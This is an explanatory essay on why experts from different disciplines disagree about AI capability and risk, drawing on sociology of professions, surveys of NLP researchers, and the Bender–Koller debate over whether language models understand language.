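# How disciplinary training shapes expert judgments about AI capability and risk

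## What disciplines are and how they could shape judgments about AI

Researchers with comparable qualifications reach opposing conclusions about what the same artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and how dangerous they are. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind most current AI. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed such fears.

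Those three share a discipline, so their discipline cannot explain why they disagree. A discipline, or field, such as linguistics or economics, is a research community with shared training, methods, journals and standards of evidence. Other disagreements do seem to follow the lines between fields. Researchers who surveyed several fields have sometimes found that the fields differ on whether AI systems understand language. The people who study AI's harms have also divided into an AI ethics community, concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, and an AI safety community, concerned mainly with advanced systems that pursue the wrong goals or escape control. It is harder to explain why an expert's field predicts their views than to determine how much it does.

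Much of the argument concerns language models. A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers gradually adjust billions of numbers in a network until the program predicts a very large body of writing well. They then train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings and tasks whose results a computer can check. A chatbot is a language model with a conversation window. An agent is a language model that can operate tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and take many steps without a person's help. Nobody writes a model's behaviour out by hand, so even its developers have to experiment to find out what it can do. Experts can therefore agree on every answer a model gave in a test and still disagree about what the answers show.

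### Capability and risk

A capability judgment is a claim about what an AI system can do now or will be able to do by some date. A risk judgment is a claim about how likely and how bad the harms from AI are. A high estimate of capability does not imply a high estimate of risk, though people often assume it does. For example, a welfare office might use a language model to screen benefit claims. One computer scientist thinks the model reads case files as well as a trained clerk and expects little harm, because officials review every refusal and claimants can appeal. A colleague thinks the model misreads unusual cases and rates the risk as high because the office will use it anyway.

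The rules of probability show how far apart the two judgments can lie:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm if capability) + P(no capability) × P(harm if no capability)

Suppose two experts both think there is an 80% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by a given date. One puts the chance that a catastrophe would follow at 1%, the other at 25%, and neither expects a catastrophe otherwise. They agree about capability, but their overall risk estimates, 0.8% and 20%, differ by a factor of 25. The probability they disagree about depends on how companies, governments and attackers would behave, and a degree in machine learning covers little of this. A person's field could therefore easily predict one of the two judgments and be almost no help in predicting the other.

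### Four explanations for a link between field and opinion

A link between field and opinion can be real and still weak. For example, members of two equally sized fields might put the chance of some AI disaster at 10% and 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points within each field. The difference between the averages would then contribute 25 to the total variance, and differences among colleagues would contribute 400. Field would explain only about 6% of the variance, even though one average is twice the other. A headline about the averages would be accurate but would usually be a poor guide to an individual's opinion.

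Where experts' judgments about AI differ by discipline, training is the obvious possible cause. Years of study give researchers concepts, trusted methods and standard examples to compare new cases with. A linguist trained on studies of how children acquire grammar may interpret a chatbot's answers differently from an engineer who learned to compare systems by test scores. If training is the cause, students in different fields should start with similar opinions and diverge as they study, and people who change fields should keep some of their old opinions.

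Selection effects could produce the same gap in a different way. A student may join an AI safety programme because they already believe that machines could become dangerous, and may leave if they stop believing it. If selection explains the gap, the gap should exist on the first day of study and grow little among those who stay. People who leave a field should also hold different opinions from those who remain.

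Incentives may also shape expert judgments. An employee of an AI company may own shares in it, and an academic critic of the industry may receive invitations and grants because of that criticism. If incentives explain experts' opinions, those opinions should correlate more strongly with employer than with degree, shift when people change jobs, and differ between signed public statements and anonymous answers. It is harder to predict which way incentives will push opinions. A company's staff benefit when the public thinks their product is powerful and lose when the public thinks it is dangerous, but an alarming claim can also advertise the product's power.

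Experts may also have access to different evidence. Developers use models before release and read internal test results. Doctors see the errors that reach a clinic, and economists see payroll data. If access explains experts' disagreements, they should narrow once everyone has examined the same material, and they should be smallest on questions where the evidence is public.

A one-time survey cannot separate these four explanations, because it records people's fields and opinions after all four causes could have had an effect. If 60% of one field and 30% of another agreed that language models understand language, any of the four could explain the difference. Comparing people by seniority only partly helps. If professors in two fields disagree more than students do, training may have changed the professors' views, doubters may have left, or the professors may have entered when the fields attracted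 different people. The causes also tend to occur together. For example, a person with a doctorate in machine learning is more likely than a philosopher to work for an AI company and to see its unreleased models. To separate the causes, researchers could follow the same people from before they choose a field, compare opinions before and after a change of job, or give the same evidence to randomly chosen experts and see whether their opinions change. Even then, several explanations may hold at once, since training influences which evidence a person thinks is worth looking at.

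### Jurisdiction, boundary work and epistemic culture

The American sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for work. He called a profession's recognised claim to define and handle a kind of problem its jurisdiction. Nnona (2006), in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History*, used the theory to explain a contest between accountants and lawyers. According to Nnona, Abbott thought such contests happen in three places: the workplace, public opinion and the law. A newcomer usually starts in the workplace, where it can take on neglected tasks without attracting much notice. It then tries to persuade the public that its ideas make better sense of the problem. Finally, it asks a legislature, court or agency for a licence, a monopoly or the right to payment.

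Psychology took this route into the treatment of mental illness, which psychiatrists dominated in the early twentieth century. Psychologists began modestly, by administering tests to predict and prevent trouble. They then argued from the universities that they should also diagnose and treat patients. Eventually they won approval for third-party payment and government recognition as independent providers.

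No profession has settled jurisdiction over whether AI is dangerous. It could be a problem in computer science, economics, ethics or national security, and the members of each field gain standing if officials accept their description of it. Drawing on Abbott, Nnona adds that a claim based on an object, such as the computer, tends to be weaker than one based on an activity, because the object may change or disappear. By that reasoning, the people who build language models do not become authorities on employment or elections merely because their models affect both. Abbott's theory fits academic fields only loosely, since most have neither clients nor licences. It also doesn't predict which answer the members of a field will give, only who gets to answer.

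In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) uses "boundary work" to mean the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science in order to separate it from whatever they exclude. His main example is John Tyndall, a professor at the Royal Institution in London who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain. The churches were an obstacle because they had power over education, and the engineers were an obstacle because their steam engines and telegraphs seemed to have been developed without scientific research. Tyndall described science as empirical and practically useful when contrasting it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when contrasting it with engineering.

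Gieryn argues that science really is both empirical and theoretical, both pure and applied, and that Tyndall chose whichever true description served the occasion. In Gieryn's view, professional interests guided that choice but do not explain the content by themselves. Incentives may likewise affect which true things about AI an expert stresses in public without changing what the expert believes. If so, public statements will make fields seem to disagree more than their members do.

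Boundary work can also exclude rivals who call themselves scientists. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists competed with phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. The anatomists' side argued that only people with the right training could judge claims about the brain. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, replied that most of these experts had already declared their contempt for his subject, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. The anatomists won, and Combe failed to get a university chair. The anatomists had reputations to protect, but they were also right about phrenology, so a boundary that benefits the group defending it may still be in the right place.

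Gieryn expected the same behaviour between disciplines and specialties within science, though his cases do not test the idea. Hoffman (2015), in *Thinking science with thinking machines*, found something similar within AI. Hoffman observed two laboratories in one American computer science department between 2004 and 2007 and attended more than 200 meetings and demonstrations. One laboratory worked on computers that reason by analogy and got most of its funding from federal agencies, including military research offices. The other worked on information search and had ties to technology firms, advertisers and venture capitalists. Each had an idea of "real AI" that excluded the other's work. Hoffman traces the tension to AI's beginnings, when the field was both an inquiry into the nature of intelligence and a branch of engineering. Two laboratories cannot show how common such divisions are, and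 the fieldwork predates today's language models. Still, if colleagues in the same department disagree about what their field is, a survey category such as "AI researcher" will group together people with very different ideas of AI.

Besides definitions, training passes on an epistemic culture, the shared practices by which a research community decides what counts as knowledge. In *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, the sociologist Knorr Cetina compared the practices of high-energy physicists with those of molecular biologists. The physicists rarely encountered the particles they studied. They spent more time designing, building and understanding their own detector than working with data, and they held that a raw measurement meant nothing until they had combined it with theory and computer simulation. In early 1991 they had about 45 rival sets of functions for the density of the particles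 inside a proton, and no way of telling which was right. They preferred to run the calculation with all of them and report the spread of the results as a margin of error.

Molecular biologists did none of this, though both fields call their work empirical and experimental. When a procedure failed, they tried several variations and kept the one that worked, usually without investigating why the first had failed. Rival theories in their field led to arguments between groups of scientists, but never to an error calculation.

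Applied to AI, the contrast suggests how two careful researchers could disagree about the same result. If a language model passed a difficult examination, a researcher with the physicists' habits would first want to know what the examination measures and how it might mislead. One with the biologists' habits might vary the questions, see that the model still passes and move on. Knorr Cetina observed working practices and did not measure opinions, so the study shows how training could matter but not how much it does. She also reports that the biologists had good reasons for their approach, since they knew too little about living organisms to copy the physicists. Their methods had developed to suit what they studied. The fields that now judge language models developed their methods for other subjects, such as human speakers, markets or ordinary software, and this alone is a reason to expect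 their first impressions to differ.

### Kinds of expertise

The idea of "equally qualified" experts also needs some care. In *Expertise Revisited I*, the Cardiff sociologists Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work and add to it, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as its practitioners do. A person can gain interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, without ever doing the work. The concept grew partly out of an argument about whether AI would need a body to master human language. Collins and Evans apply it widely, including to managers of large technical projects and to peer reviewers, who both depend on it, the reviewers when they assess work they could not have done themselves.

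Collins spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, then took part in an imitation game, in which judges compare written answers and try to pick out the impostor. He passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, but the conditions were favourable. The organisers banned mathematical questions, nobody asked about his personal history, and editors removed obvious signs of style from the answers. Collins and Evans conjecture that someone who has only talked with practitioners could in principle do as well as they could in any test that uses language alone. They call this bold and accept that it may be wrong.

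Collins and Evans are firm that interactional expertise takes a long time to acquire. Collins passed a test of it after nearly a decade of immersion, and he and Evans object to looser uses of the term by people who have not shown that they have the skill. Hoffman reports reaching interactional expertise in two AI laboratories after about a year, enough to follow their basic assumptions and algorithms and to hold a conversation about the wider field. Collins and Evans also point out that a clear account of a science can leave readers feeling that they understand it when they do not. Anyone whose view of language models comes from good popular writing could make that mistake, and so could a machine-learning engineer who has read one engaging book on labour markets.

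Few large questions about AI fall within a single field's contributory expertise. Whether language models will displace half of all office workers depends on what the models will be able to do and on wages, management and law. An engineer can contribute to the first part and an economist to the second, but each can at best converse about the rest, so both speak partly outside their expertise when they answer the whole question. If Collins and Evans are right that people can come to understand a field by talking with its experts, long conversation between the fields should reduce any disagreement that comes from not knowing the other side's evidence, and any disagreement that remained would need another explanation.

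## Surveys of researchers on whether language models are intelligent or understand language

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that gets computers to handle human language, helped to invent language models. If a shared discipline produced shared judgments about AI, they should largely agree about what these models can do. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, a questionnaire in which NLP researchers responded to 32 contested statements. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

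### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Of the 480 people who completed the questionnaire, 327 had co-authored at least two recent papers in the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. The published results cover only these 327, about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who met that condition. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree, disagree, or decline to take a side. The percentages below count weak agreement as agreement and leave out the people who declined.

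Of the NLP researchers surveyed, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The statement was about what such a model could achieve, not about any existing one, so a respondent could agree while thinking that the language models of 2022 understood nothing. Agreement rose to 67% when the statement described a model that also learned from other data, such as images or sensor readings. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. Some respondents must therefore believe that a model could learn to understand language from text alone but that no text-only test could measure how well it does.

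Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Many complained about this, though no more than 5% rejected any of these questions as ill-posed. Two respondents who agreed on every fact about language models could have given opposite answers because they used the word differently.

In 2022, NLP researchers were split about evenly on whether a language model could understand language, so knowing that someone worked in NLP did not help predict their answer. Respondents anticipated the split, predicting on average that 49% would agree. They were much worse at predicting their colleagues' views on scale. They expected 47% to believe that larger versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. They also expected 53% to want more use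 of insights from fields such as sociolinguistics and cognitive science, but 82% did. Since NLP researchers misjudged each other by about 30 percentage points on these questions, outsiders who know the field from its most prominent voices are unlikely to do better.

### Gender, region and beliefs about method

More men (58%) than women (37%) agreed that a text-only model could understand language. The gap between regions was larger, with 61% agreeing in the United States and 31% in Europe. All the respondents worked in NLP, so neither gap is between disciplines. Part of the gender gap may come from men and women doing different kinds of NLP. Women were also more likely than men (65% against 42%) to think that solving some important practical problems would require explicit representations of language structure based on linguistic theory. But Michael and colleagues did not report whether the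 gap in opinions about understanding is smaller between men and women who do similar work.

Michael and colleagues tested how well demographic characteristics predicted opinions using Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. No characteristic had a correlation stronger than 0.25, in either direction, with responses to any of the 32 statements. The strongest was between working in industry and rejecting the claim that private firms have too much influence on the field. Among industry respondents, 58% accepted that claim, compared with 82% of academics. Either incentives or selection effects could explain this difference.

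Living in the United States had a correlation of 0.22 with agreeing that a text-only model could understand language. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two rankings have in common, here about 5%. Gender had a correlation of at most 0.19 with agreeing, or less than 4% of the variation, even though the percentages of men and women who agreed differed by 21 points.

Respondents' other opinions predicted their answers better than their backgrounds did:

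| Opinion or characteristic | Correlation with "a text-only model could understand language" |
|---|---|
| Recent progress is a significant step towards artificial general intelligence | +0.42 |
| Explicit linguistic structure is necessary for some important problems | −0.38 |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | −0.35 |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | −0.30 |
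| Lives in the United States | +0.22 |

Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, though here too respondents used their own definitions. The correlation of −0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variation, nearly three times as much as for living in the United States. Such a correlation would be expected if researchers' ideas about which methods work shape what they think a model could achieve, but it does not establish that they do. Someone who already believes that a model could learn language from text alone has less reason to think that it needs a linguist's representations, so the two answers may express a single opinion. The comparison also favours opinions over personal characteristics, because a characteristic that few respondents share cannot correlate strongly with anything, even if everyone who has it gives the same answer.

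Michael and colleagues also looked for sets of answers that tended to vary together, and found that respondents did not fall neatly into two camps. The most prominent set, which ranged from enthusiasm for large models to doubt about them, accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in the data. The eight most prominent sets together accounted for 41.1%.

The questionnaire could have tested the effect of training better, because respondents also ticked the subfields they had worked in. Of these respondents, 129 ticked machine learning for NLP and 54 ticked the category for linguistic theory and cognitive modelling, and they could tick both. If training in linguistics makes researchers more sceptical of language models, these groups should have answered differently. The published paper reports how many people ticked each subfield but not how they answered, and its chart of demographic correlations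 does not include subfields. The ceiling of 0.25 therefore applies to characteristics such as gender, region, employer and seniority, and is not evidence that training has little effect.

Thirty-six percent of respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Women were more likely to think so (46%), but less likely to believe that a text-only model could understand language. Among respondents who expected NLP to have a good effect on the world in future, 32% thought such a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not.

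The 51% figure is less exact than it looks because the sample did not match the ACL's membership. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of members, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Americans were more likely to agree, so a sample with the right share of them would probably have produced a lower figure, about 45% if everyone else had answered as the non-American respondents did. Michael and colleagues chose not to make corrections of this kind, partly because the few Asian researchers who replied may not be typical of those who did not. They also suspect that some respondents used their answers to signal which side of a familiar argument they were on. If so, even an anonymous questionnaire would not fully separate private judgment from public position.

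### A survey across several fields

Quanta Magazine (2025) wrote in its introduction to an oral history of NLP that the growth of large language models had surprised many people in the field. By late 2024, researchers in many disciplines had used chatbots. Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* and received 303 complete responses. The largest groups came from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics, with smaller ones from cognitive science, philosophy, mathematics and other fields. Most respondents worked at universities in north-western Europe or North America.

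Højer and colleagues asked about the intelligence of existing systems, not their understanding. They first listed ten possible criteria of intelligence, each with a short definition, and asked respondents which ones mattered to their own use of the word. Most respondents (86%) chose generalization, which the questionnaire defined as handling new types of data and situations successfully. Adaptability and reasoning each got 83%, while only 23% chose having a body in a physical environment. Respondents' choices did not differ significantly between fields.

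This counts against the idea that researchers from different fields misunderstand each other because each field has its own concept of intelligence, but doesn't rule it out. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that a neuroscientist and a computational linguist can both tick "reasoning" and mean different things by it. Some fields also had so few respondents that only a very large difference would have been detectable. Another 86 people began the questionnaire but didn't finish it, and many stopped just after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues suggest that even researchers interested in intelligence may find it hard to specify what they mean by it.

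Only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems such as ChatGPT were intelligent. When respondents chose which living things and machines on a list they considered intelligent, chatbots ranked between ants and amoebas. Respondents from different fields had chosen similar criteria for intelligence, but their views on whether current systems were intelligent varied by field and career stage.

| Respondents | Agreed that current systems are intelligent |
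|---|---|
| All | 29% |
| Human-computer interaction (8 people) | about 60% |
| Cognitive science | about 45% |
| Computational social science | about 45% |
| Artificial intelligence | about 27% |
| Computational linguistics | about 14% |
| Students | about 56% |
| Postdoctoral researchers | about 48% |
| Senior researchers | about 23% |

The result for human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, means very little because the field had only eight respondents. If one or two of them had answered differently, the majority would have disappeared. The low figure for AI researchers is more surprising, since they might be expected to think highly of their own field's products.

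### How much a respondent's field revealed

Højer and colleagues measured the link between field and answer with Cramér's V, a number between 0 (no association) and 1 (the strongest possible association). To calculate it, one makes a table with a row for each field and a column for each answer, and works out how many people each cell would contain if field and answer were unrelated. Then:

χ² = sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² / expected

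V = √(χ² / (n × m))

Here n is the number of respondents, and m is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Suppose 50 of 100 psychologists and 30 of 100 engineers say that a chatbot is intelligent. If field made no difference, 40 in each group would say yes and 60 would say no. Each of the four actual counts differs from the expected count by 10, so χ² is 100/40 + 100/40 + 100/60 + 100/60, or about 8.3. A gap of 20 percentage points between these two equal groups thus gives a V of √(8.3/200), or only about 0.2.

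Højer and colleagues found an association between researchers' field and whether they judged current systems to be intelligent (V = 0.27, p = 0.001). If field and answer were unrelated, an association at least this strong would appear by chance in about one in a thousand samples. The link is therefore probably real, but the p-value does not measure how well a particular researcher's field predicts their answer.

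Knowing each respondent's field would improve the accuracy of guesses about their answers to this question by less than one percentage point. About 213 of the 300 people who answered (71%) said no, so guessing "no" for everyone would be right about 213 times. A majority said no in every field except human-computer interaction, where about five of the eight respondents said yes. Guessing "yes" for those eight people would raise the number of correct guesses from 213 to 215.

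Knowing a researcher's field is more useful for estimating the probability that they will give a particular answer. The right estimate is 14% for a computational linguist and 45% for a cognitive scientist, so the overall figure of 29% would be off by at least 15 points for either. The 31-point gap between the fields is almost the same as the gap Michael and colleagues found between American and European NLP researchers, although they asked a different question of a different sample.

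Even 0.27 probably overstates the link between field and opinion. V cannot be negative, so random differences between groups always push it up, especially when there are many small groups. The questionnaire listed 15 research areas, including "other". If field had nothing to do with opinion, 300 people spread over 15 areas would still produce a V of about 0.22 on average. Squaring V roughly estimates the share of variation in answers that is associated with field. That share is about 7% for the reported figure, but under 3% after subtracting the amount expected by chance.

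### Career stage and research goals

The link with career stage was weaker still (V = 0.164, p = 0.033), even though more than half of students thought that current systems were intelligent and about 77% of senior researchers did not. "No" was the most common answer overall, and human-computer interaction was the only field where, as among students, "yes" was more common.

Long training is only one possible cause of this difference by seniority. Students may also use chatbots more often or differently. Most respondents worked at universities, and researchers who found the systems impressive may have left for companies.

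Researchers' goals were about as closely associated with their answers as their field was. The 16.2% who counted creating intelligent technology among their goals were more likely than others to think that current systems were intelligent (V = 0.208, p = 0.004). Those who studied or criticised technology's effects on society were more likely to disagree strongly that they were (V = 0.248, p = 0.001). Yet researchers who named AI as their field were among the most sceptical. Højer and colleagues conclude that working in the field called AI and trying to build intelligent machines are separate things. Hoffman's two laboratories, which shared a department but disagreed about what real AI was, illustrate how that can happen. The direction of cause is unclear here too, since people who think intelligent machines are within reach have more reason to try to build them.

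Researchers' opinions of AI may also affect what they call their field. Computational linguistics and NLP overlap heavily and share the ACL's conferences, so many people could truthfully choose either label. In 2024 the linguist Emily Bender published *ACL Is Not an AI Conference*, and others in the field replied. This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense. If researchers who dislike the idea of intelligent machines prefer to call themselves computational linguists, their scepticism partly explains their choice of label, and the 14% figure is weaker evidence of how training in linguistics shapes opinions.

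Højer and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, their own contacts and mailing lists for particular research communities. In *What do we even mean by 'intelligence'*, a message to one neuroscience list, Heinrich presented the survey as a chance to say what the word means and whether it applies to ChatGPT. People with strong views on those questions were probably more likely to reply. If mainly sceptics replied in one field and mainly enthusiasts in another, the survey would show a gap between the fields that does not exist among their members as a whole.

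### Expectations of future systems

Respondents were somewhat more optimistic about future systems built on similar technology. Forty percent agreed that these would be intelligent, and the proportion who strongly disagreed fell from 31% for current systems to 16%. Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between fields or career stages on this question, though answers still varied with respondents' research goals.

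The result gives some reason to think that the fields differ more in how they judge current systems' performance than in what they consider possible. If each discipline taught its members a different view of what this kind of machine could ever do, the fields should have disagreed about future systems at least as much as about current ones. The evidence is weak, because the survey had so few people in some fields that it could easily have missed a real difference. The question also asked whether future systems would be intelligent if current ones were not, which had no obvious answer for people who already considered current systems intelligent.

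### Changes since the surveys

In 2024, Højer and colleagues asked respondents which abilities existing chatbots lacked, and only 36% ticked language understanding. The researchers contrast this with the even split in 2022 and see signs that opinion had already moved. But the 2022 question was very different, since it asked what a text-only model could do with enough resources. The 2024 result also does not imply that the other 64% believed chatbots understood language, because respondents did not necessarily think a chatbot had every ability they left unticked. As Højer and colleagues note, 47% did not tick embodiment, although ChatGPT has no body. The change in opinion since 2022 could therefore be much smaller than it appears.

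The evidence that the systems have changed is firmer. Højer and colleagues asked which existing tests measure intelligence, and 62% of respondents said that no adequate test exists. Respondents showed little support for the Turing test, IQ tests, professional examinations or the usual language-model benchmarks. Generalization tests, which check how well a system handles material unlike its training data, were the most popular option, with 37%. Højer and colleagues give the example of ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid.

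*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on a harder second version of the ARC test. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a third version, which places the system in unfamiliar interactive environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

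In the 2024 survey, 54% of respondents said that current systems lacked generalization. Those who also considered tests like ARC a good measure of intelligence now have a strong reason to change their minds. They could instead decide that the tests measure something narrower than they had assumed, or that intelligence requires more than they had said. If researchers in some fields change their view of the systems and those in others change their view of the tests, the differences between fields could grow even though everyone has seen the same scores.

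Recent publications contain examples of both reactions, but they can't show how common either is. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding*, a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, that large language models appear to have some understanding of language. Readers of the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) discussed a paper on whether language models already have human-level intelligence. One objected that the paper's argument in effect equated human intelligence with the ability to do many separate tasks that once needed a person, and another called its definition too broad.

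## The dispute over what it means for a language model to understand

By the time of the 2022 survey, NLP researchers had been arguing for years over what it means to "understand" language. The linguist Emily Bender told Quanta Magazine that she had grown tired of arguing on Twitter with people who insisted that language models really do understand. She and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, set out their case in an academic paper, hoping to end the argument. It continued, but their paper offered a definition, and the main replies start from it.

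### Bender and Koller's argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Form is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth.
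2. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
3. A language model's training data contain only forms.
4. Forms alone carry too little information for a learner to work out what they relate to.
5. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, or what a speaker uses the expression to achieve. To understand is to get from e to i. A listener who hears "It's cold in here" needs the conventional meaning, that the temperature is low, and then uses the situation to work out that the speaker wants someone to close the window. Conventional meanings don't give a language model a way to understand, because they also connect to something outside language. Someone who knows what a sentence conventionally means has a way to test whether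 it is true.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that forms carry too little information about meaning. In a hypothetical language, speakers might use the word for the sun and the word for the moon in exactly the same patterns. If the two words swapped meanings, every text would stay the same, so no amount of text could reveal which word meant the sun. Real languages are much less symmetrical, and part of the dispute is how much that helps a learner.

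The paper is best known for a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at detecting statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

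Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot follow them, since it has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object. It has noticed that B often answered similar messages with praise, so it sends praise, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to send. In Bender and Koller's view, A had been supplying the meaning of the octopus's replies.

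Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice, which counts against the paper's forecast that a system trained on form would eventually fail in a way that exposed its lack of understanding. Bender and Koller had considered the objection that a very large amount of text might be enough, and answered that people keep forming new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This answer assumes that the octopus memorises and does not generalise. Under their definition, however, a system could give good advice about bears and still not know what a bear is.

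They also appeal to research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learned a new word when the speaker was attending to the same object as they were, but not when the speaker was hidden behind a screen. These studies are good evidence about how children learn, but little evidence about whether a very different learner could learn from text alone.

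The argument also covers fewer systems than people on either side often assume. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. They accept that photographs, records of interaction or pairs of sentences labelled with how they relate could supply some meaning. Developers now train chatbots to do more than predict text, and often train them on images too. The 2020 argument therefore leaves open whether such systems understand anything.

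### Replies from psychology, philosophy and neuroscience

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill of the AI company DeepMind reject the premise that meaning lies outside language. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) draws on research into human concepts, which has found many words whose meaning does not depend on any object. "Justice" has no object to point at, and a "perpetual motion machine" cannot exist. Even "postage stamp" is less concrete than it looks, because a country could issue stamps made of clear glass or too small to see, and people would still recognise them as stamps from how they relate to payment, letters and delivery. According to conceptual role theory, a word's meaning is largely its place in a network of such relations. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference, the connection between a word and an object, as an optional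 part of meaning.

If they are right, text can teach a good deal of meaning, because people's concepts shaped the text. They cite a study in which a model trained on text learned much of the structure of colour, such as which colours are similar. In other work, a few examples that tied words to real colours were enough to align the whole structure with the world. The relations between words in real languages are apparently asymmetrical enough to rule out most ways of matching words to things. Bender and Koller could accept all these results, since they already grant that models learn which words are similar, and call this a reflection of meaning. Both pairs think that text supplies a pattern of relations but not the link to objects, and they disagree about whether that pattern counts as meaning.

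Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, treat reference as central but deny that a speaker needs contact with an object to refer to it. Matthew Mandelkern, a philosopher, and Tal Linzen, a linguist, compare imagined cases, a common method in the philosophy of language. In one case, ants crawling through sand trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" by chance. In the other, Luke, a logic student, sends the same sentence in a text message. He has read only one line about Peano, and it was wrong, since Gödel produced the proof. The ants' pattern is not about anybody, but Luke's message is a false statement about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is mistaken.

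Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to history, since Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Philosophers call this view externalism, because what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. A language model's training text has the same kind of history, so it is more than bare form. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models' words do refer, which depends on whether a model belongs to the community of speakers and perhaps on whether it implicitly intends to use words as the community does. Their question is also narrower than Bender and Koller's. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so a model could refer to bears without knowing what to do about one.

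Other philosophers with the same training have reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept externalism but point out that for Saul Kripke, one of its founders, a speaker who picks up a name from others must intend to use it for the same thing they did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Intentions also settle whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even implicit intentions, because their training teaches them only which pieces of text follow which. The two philosophers still think that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's output.

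One of their supporting points, that a model encodes "bat" the same way whatever it means, is weak because it describes only the input stage. Later stages combine each word with its surroundings, so the model's internal states can differ for the animal and the cricket bat. Their objection that any set of internal codes is open to endless interpretations still stands. The debate continues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), which grants that inherited history may connect a model's words to earlier human uses but finds the externalist account underdescribed.

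Cognitive neuroscientists drew on evidence that language and thought are separable in people. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world. Brain scans show a network that responds when people read or produce sentences but not when they do arithmetic or reason about other people's minds. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language after brain damage, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect.

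Fluent text is therefore weak evidence that a model can think, and mistakes in reasoning don't show that it lacks command of language. Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had largely mastered formal competence in English. On a test that pairs grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, a model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86%, compared with 89% for people. In an April 2024 version of their paper, they called functional competence patchy. Models have improved greatly at reasoning tasks since then, as the ARC results show, so that judgment is out of date even if the distinction between formal and functional competence is sound.

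Mahowald and colleagues also split "semantics", the study of meaning, between their two categories. They count knowing what words mean and how meanings combine as formal competence, and general knowledge of the world as functional competence. A linguist and a neuroscientist could both say that a model "has semantics" and mean different abilities.

### Evidence from inside the models and from their mistakes

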